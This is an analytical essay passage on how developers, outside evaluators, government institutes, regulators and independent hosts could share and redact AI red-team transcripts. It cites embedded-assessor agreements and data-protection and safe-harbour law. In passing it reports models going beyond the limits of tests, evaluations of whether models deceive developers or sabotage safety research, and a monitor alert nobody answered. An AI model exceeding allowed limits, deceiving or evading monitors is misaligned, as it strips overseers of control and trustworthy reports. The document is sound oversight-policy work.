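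Such a statement is useful because it can warn readers that evidence is missing without revealing the evidence. It works only if the evaluator is willing to annoy the company. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, but it still risked losing future access. METR acknowledges that it considered whether its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for its openness. But an evaluator with a legal right to return wouldn't have had to consider this.

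### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's earlier contracts were stricter in some ways. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, who needed the company's written approval to publish. One excerpt defines confidential information to include the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and anything an assessor creates by using such a model. If the agent in the forty-turn session ran on an unreleased model, the tester's own transcript would be confidential under this clause. The agreement's terms were also confidential, so an assessor would have needed permission even to describe the restrictions.

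OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results. Both policies are reasonable, but a company that can refuse approval can also hold up an unwelcome finding by delaying approval, without having to dispute it.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement and stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Lawyers have an obvious role in protecting secrets, but it is harder to think of a safety reason for involving the communications team, whose job includes protecting the company's reputation.

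Anthropic has also used its redaction rights heavily. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders will find this reason hard to assess, because text that would speed up a dangerous race would also help Anthropic's competitors. METR still published an estimate that worried people and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, but readers had to trust METR for much of the evidence.

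### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer's premises or systems under agreed terms. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. That is too late to catch some of the most serious problems, which can arise during training or while a company is using a model internally. Apollo wanted evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

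On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
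| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site, with a public report |

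Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR's access includes records of what the model did during training and testing, so the arrangement partly involves reading transcripts.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They work at OpenAI on devices it provides, and the company approves each person after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

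Working at the developer's site helps keep exploits and raw reasoning from leaking, as in any secure research environment. It may also let the developer see which files an assessor opens and what she searches for. That advance notice would give the developer time to prepare an explanation, though it can't easily hide a problem the assessor has already found.

Transluce controls the text of its report, with two exceptions. First, OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of trade secrets and other non-public information, though Transluce can say publicly whether these redactions significantly affected its conclusions. Second, Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that such a model was deceiving its users, it could tell OpenAI and the board committee that receives the unredacted report, but not the public.

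Some secrecy is defensible, because results about an unreleased model could reveal its abilities to competitors or attackers. But a complete bar on disclosing them seems too broad. It covers even a finding such as "the tests missed deception in one of four models", from which a competitor would learn almost nothing. It also lasts for as long as the company keeps the model internal, even if thousands of employees and agents use it every day. Under the 2025 excerpt, a model's outputs stopped counting as confidential on that ground once OpenAI had released the model. That rule is better, but it gives the public nothing if the company never releases the model.

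#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

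OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

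EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reported a complaint from Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think this may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

Withholding Slack messages is easier to defend than restricting Apollo to one part of one training run. Slack contains a lot of sensitive material unrelated to safety tests, and the intrusion at Anthropic in October showed how much an outsider can learn from staff messages. An assessor can do useful work without them. The restriction on Apollo is more damaging because failures elsewhere would never appear in the transcripts it reads. Even if true, a conclusion such as "we found no deception" would then be nearly worthless as a description of the company's models.

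Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limitations to readers as an essential part of the agreement. Under the 2025 excerpt that made the terms confidential, Apollo would have needed OpenAI's permission to do so.

### Who hears an appeal against a redaction?

Apollo's agreement has a rule to address the conflict of interest. As Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The rule is hard to enforce when a finding is unfavourable and also involves confidential information. In the example of the ignored alert at turn 18, the details of the monitor are confidential, so OpenAI could redact the line under the rule even if its real motive were to hide the finding.

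Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish information from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from rumours and readers from employees' mistakes. But if only one employee knows that nobody answered the alert, OpenAI has to confirm its own failure before Apollo can publish it.

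Under Transluce's agreement, disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, so it can compare a redaction with the original text. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can in effect stop the company from releasing a model.

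The committee is less independent than an outside court or regulator would be. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical campaign page, nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. Those nine have a duty to a company that may face embarrassment. Committee members may well put safety first, but if they don't, an assessor who loses an appeal has no way to show it.

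A fairer process would need little more than a written reason for each redaction and a deadline for the decision. The developer would have to say whether a line contains a usable attack, a trade secret or someone's private data. An outside reviewer could then ask whether a shorter redaction would be enough. For the alert at turn 18, the developer could remove the explanation of how the monitor detected the attack and leave the statement that nobody responded.

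#### What AEF-1 adds

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. If every report describes access, payment and redaction in the same way, readers can compare assessments and see which company allowed less than the others. Evaluators can also cite the standard in negotiations, which helps a small nonprofit bargaining with a very large company.

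AEF-1 doesn't oblige a developer to do anything, and an assessor could document every restriction accurately against the standard and still have seen too few transcripts to judge the model. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's own expectations for assessors, which include four priority areas and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for an exploit, but a company could also use it to delay a finding about its own carelessness, where there is nothing to patch.

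### A dispute over talking to outsiders

The quality of embedded access also depends on whether employees feel able to speak. On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published a letter a week later denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They wrote that the company's statements had made former colleagues afraid to work in previously normal ways. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

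Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three were involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident. NPR reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who examined the incident. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He is a party to the dispute, so his view of the company's motives calls for some caution, but he knows better than most people what the evaluators needed.

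Nobody outside has enough evidence to settle who is right about the dismissals, but the dispute matters for transcript access either way. If OpenAI is right, staff can leak secrets in conversations with outside evaluators, and keeping monitored laptops in a locked room won't prevent that. If the researchers are right, employees have learned that helping an evaluator can get them fired. Clear written rules would help in both cases. An employee who knows she may discuss any transcript in the assessor's approved set, but not next year's products, is less likely to reveal too much or to say nothing.

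### Government institutes

Governments already test advanced models through bodies such as AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States. The developer doesn't pay their staff, who can work with security agencies on exploits that few universities could handle safely. These bodies can also do urgent work quickly because they have permanent staff and computers and don't have to raise money for each study.

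Both institutes have relied mainly on voluntary agreements with developers, which makes their legal position weaker than it looks. A company can give one institute less than the other, or less than its competitors give. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. A model's reasoning is especially useful for answering that question, but they had the full chain of thought for three Claude models and not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

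The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Companies that refuse risk a fine. However, these powers don't give other researchers a right to read the resulting transcripts.

Governments also have a conflict of interest, because some of their agencies want exploits for spying. By most accounts, the US National Security Agency didn't tell Microsoft when it first found the flaw that the WannaCry worm later used. Britain and the United States both have procedures for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. An institute that collects exploits from several developers could become a tempting source for such agencies. Before handing over the forty-turn session, a developer could reasonably ask for a written promise that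 the library's maintainers will be told about the flaw.

A government host would not necessarily be secure either. OpenAI has disclosed that its models went beyond the intended limits of tests run by outside evaluators, including AISI. Public bodies may also have to answer freedom-of-information requests. British law has exemptions for national security and commercial secrets, so a request is unlikely to lead to the release of an exploit, but officials would have to defend each refusal.

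### Vetting by a regulator

The EU's Digital Services Act uses a different model, in which a regulator approves researchers and the company must give them data. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request non-public data to study serious risks to society, such as threats to public health or elections, or to assess whether a company's measures against those risks work.

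A 2025 delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law, made the system usable. It took effect on October 29, 2025. The process has these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU website, describing the project, the data needed, the funding and the security arrangements.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base checks the application. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the result and promise to publish the findings free of charge.
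3. If the regulator approves, normally within 80 working days, it sends the company a request that sets out how the researcher will get access. This can be a secure research environment.
4. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
5. The regulator has another 15 days to decide on the objection.

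The company can object but no longer has the final say, and it can't reject a researcher because it disliked her previous paper. For transcripts, most disputes would arise at step 4. A developer could truthfully say that an exploit endangers security, and the regulator would need experts who could tell whether redacting turns 22 to 36 would solve the problem.

Article 40 is currently a poor fit for most red-team transcripts. It covers designated services, and a developer that sells models only to businesses may never have one. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for designation. But even for a designated chatbot, a researcher would have to connect the transcripts to the service and to risks within the EU. The delegated act mentions data from tests of new features before their release, which might cover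 red teaming of the chatbot. That provision would be hard to apply to an experimental agent attacking a simulated network in a laboratory.

The process is also slow. Eighty working days are about sixteen weeks, and an objection can add another month before the researcher sees anything. That delay is tolerable for a study of how testers persuade models, but for a study of an exploit, developers may have fixed the flaw by then or criminals may be exploiting it. Enforcement takes even longer. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

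Vetting by a regulator wouldn't ensure that the company's data is complete, because the company would still extract the files. A regulator that has never seen the archive may not notice if 20 transcripts are missing.

### An independent host

An independent host would be a university, data archive or nonprofit that receives transcripts from developers and manages outside researchers' access to them. The UK Data Service and PhysioNet do this for other kinds of sensitive data. A host that serves many developers could apply one set of rules to all of them, and researchers could compare failures across different developers' models without negotiating several contracts.

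An independent host could also protect researchers' secrets, such as unpublished test questions or attacks that they don't want a developer to train on. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. A host can hold both sets of material and let neither side see the other's, but everyone then has to trust the host.

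Experience with social media shows that an independent host can miss errors in data the company prepares. In 2018 a group of academics set up Social Science One to give researchers access to Facebook's data through a commission independent of the company. Facebook took until February 2020 to release the main dataset, partly because of privacy concerns. In September 2021, after researchers had already used the data in their studies, Facebook admitted that it covered only about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could detect. The omission was probably a mistake, but the commission hadn't caught it because Facebook had prepared the files.

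In the 1970s, American pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names before sharing them. The FAA generally doesn't penalize an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. The arrangement works partly because NASA has no power to punish anyone. A host for AI transcripts might get fuller records if developers knew that sharing them wouldn't automatically lead to a fine. That protection shouldn't cover crimes or deliberate concealment, which NASA's program also excludes.

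Security is the best argument against an independent host. The host would have a copy of every developer's most dangerous transcripts, and a thief could steal them all in one break-in. The attacks on METR showed how quickly criminals notice an organisation with access to advanced models. A host would need security at least as good as that of the developers it serves, and it would have to pay for this every year, even when few researchers apply.

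| | Developer | Government institute | Regulator under Article 40 | Independent host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its own contracts | Mostly voluntary agreements, with stronger powers in the EU | A legal duty, but only for designated services | Deposit agreements, unless a law requires more |
| Independence | Weak, since it is also the subject | Good towards developers, less so towards spy agencies | Good in choosing researchers, but the company prepares the data | Good, if no single developer funds it |
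| Security | No extra copy | Access to security agencies, but usually an extra copy | Depends on the access the regulator specifies | One target containing several archives |
| Speed | Days if the company is willing | Fast once an agreement exists | Four months or more | Slow to set up, then probably weeks |
| Cost | Falls on the developer and the evaluators | Falls on taxpayers | Shared by the regulator, company and researcher | Needs permanent outside funding |

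A developer can grant access faster than a regulator. METR was on OpenAI's premises within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, before any application under Article 40 would have passed the first check. But such visits can take a lot of staff time. Three people for six days is 18 person-days of work, while Apollo's six people for four months come to roughly 500. Few outside groups can lend a company that much staff time without payment, so the number of assessors will stay small unless someone else pays for them.

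### Data-protection duties

The duties that come with personal data still apply when transcripts move to another organisation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides why and how to use personal data is a controller and must have a legal basis for using it. If a host only stores transcripts on a developer's instructions, the developer remains the controller and the host is a processor, with duties set out in a contract. A host that decides for itself which researchers to admit is probably a controller too, and people whose data it holds could complain to it directly.

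The customer in the forty-turn session gave her email address and complaint to a software company so that it could solve her problem. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if safeguards are in place, which helps the researcher. But a tester who pasted in the complaint to make an attack look ordinary would struggle to argue that this was research the customer could have expected. The company should address that first use before it shares the transcript.

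The law also requires data holders to keep no more personal data than their purpose requires. Since most researchers don't need the real complaint, replacing it with an invented one is often a legal duty as well as good practice. Data about health, religion, sexuality or political opinions needs an additional justification. If the complaint mentioned an illness, a general interest in AI safety might not be enough.

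Normally a new holder must tell people that it has their data. Researchers can be exempt if telling people would take disproportionate effort, which is plausible for an archive of millions of transcripts in which nobody knows whose names appear, but less plausible for one customer whose email address is in the transcript. Data holders generally have 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That deadline is hard to meet if they have never checked which transcripts contain real people's data.

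Removing names may not end these duties. A developer that can still link a de-identified record to a person is holding personal data. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that the same record may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. This could mean fewer duties for a researcher in a locked environment. But as language models get better at re-identifying people, fewer recipients will be able to say they have no such means.

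A developer can also use privacy law as an excuse to withhold a transcript, citing the customer's rights even when a ten-minute edit would protect her. Whoever hears appeals should ask the developer what the privacy problem is and why editing wouldn't solve it.

### Legal safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules won't face legal action or other penalties. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for two kinds. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the usual rules for reporting flaws. A technical one would protect them from account suspensions, with an independent body reviewing applicants or hearing their appeals.

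These promises would mainly help researchers who make their own transcripts. An academic who tests a public chatbot doesn't need the developer's archive, or its approval to publish. That makes independent testing the best check on what companies choose to share. But her tests may break the terms of service, because a researcher's jailbreak attempt looks just like an attacker's.

US law only partly protects outside researchers. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover testing a model for bias, which isn't ordinarily considered a security flaw. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks so that they could test AI models for bias and other harmful output. The US Copyright Office recommended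 against it, largely because the main obstacle was companies' control of accounts and services, which the exemption wouldn't have changed.

Researchers who read a developer's existing transcripts need different protection. They have permission to read them, so hacking law is rarely the problem, but they could break a confidentiality agreement by telling someone about a serious finding. American trade-secret law protects people who confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law. It wouldn't cover a researcher who told a journalist, or one who reported dangerous behaviour that broke no law.

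California's 2025 law on advanced AI also protects certain employees who report serious risks. An embedded assessor isn't the developer's employee, so she may have nearly the same access as an employee without that protection. To address this, contracts could let assessors report an urgent danger to a named regulator without the developer's consent. Transluce's agreement lets it go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is useful but keeps the warning within OpenAI.

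A safe harbour shouldn't protect someone who publishes an unfixed exploit, even if they call it research, and no company can waive the criminal law on child sexual abuse material. Re-identification also needs a rule. In Britain it is an offence to re-identify de-identified personal data without the data holder's consent, but people who do it to test whether the protection works have a defence if they act in the public interest and promptly report what they find. A transcript archive could write a similar exception into its access agreement, so that a researcher who finds she can identify a customer has a reason to report it.

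### Dividing the decisions

Several bodies can share control over transcripts. The developer's strongest claim is to store the files, because a second copy of an unfixed exploit helps thieves more than researchers. It has a much weaker claim to choose the sample, vet the researchers or judge appeals against its own redactions, and another body could do those jobs without moving the files.

Whenever the developer creates a transcript, it could give an outside body a hash of the file, along with basic facts such as the date, the model and the type of test. The outside body could then draw a random sample from the resulting list and use the hashes to check the files it receives. To catch transcripts missing from the list, it could compare the list with records of computing use. In the Facebook case, a simple comparison of the data with the number of American users might have revealed that half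 of them were missing.

The outside body would also approve researchers, who would read the most dangerous transcripts on the developer's premises and the rest in an independent environment. The developer could request redactions if it gave reasons, and a small panel with access to the original text would decide disputes within, say, 30 days. Security redactions would expire once the vulnerability was fixed, unless the panel renewed them. Developers could pay for this through a fee based on their size, so that none could punish an unwelcome decision by withdrawing its money.

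The panel would sometimes be wrong. Publishing an exploit can't be undone, but an embarrassing passage that was wrongly withheld can still be released later. The developer should therefore be able to briefly delay publication whenever it claims that a passage contains a working attack, even if the panel disagrees. It shouldn't be able to delay a passage that shows only that someone ignored an alert.

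No law seems to give an outside body these powers over red-team transcripts in general, so for now developers would have to accept them by contract. Developers are more likely to agree before an incident than after one, when they know what the transcripts contain.
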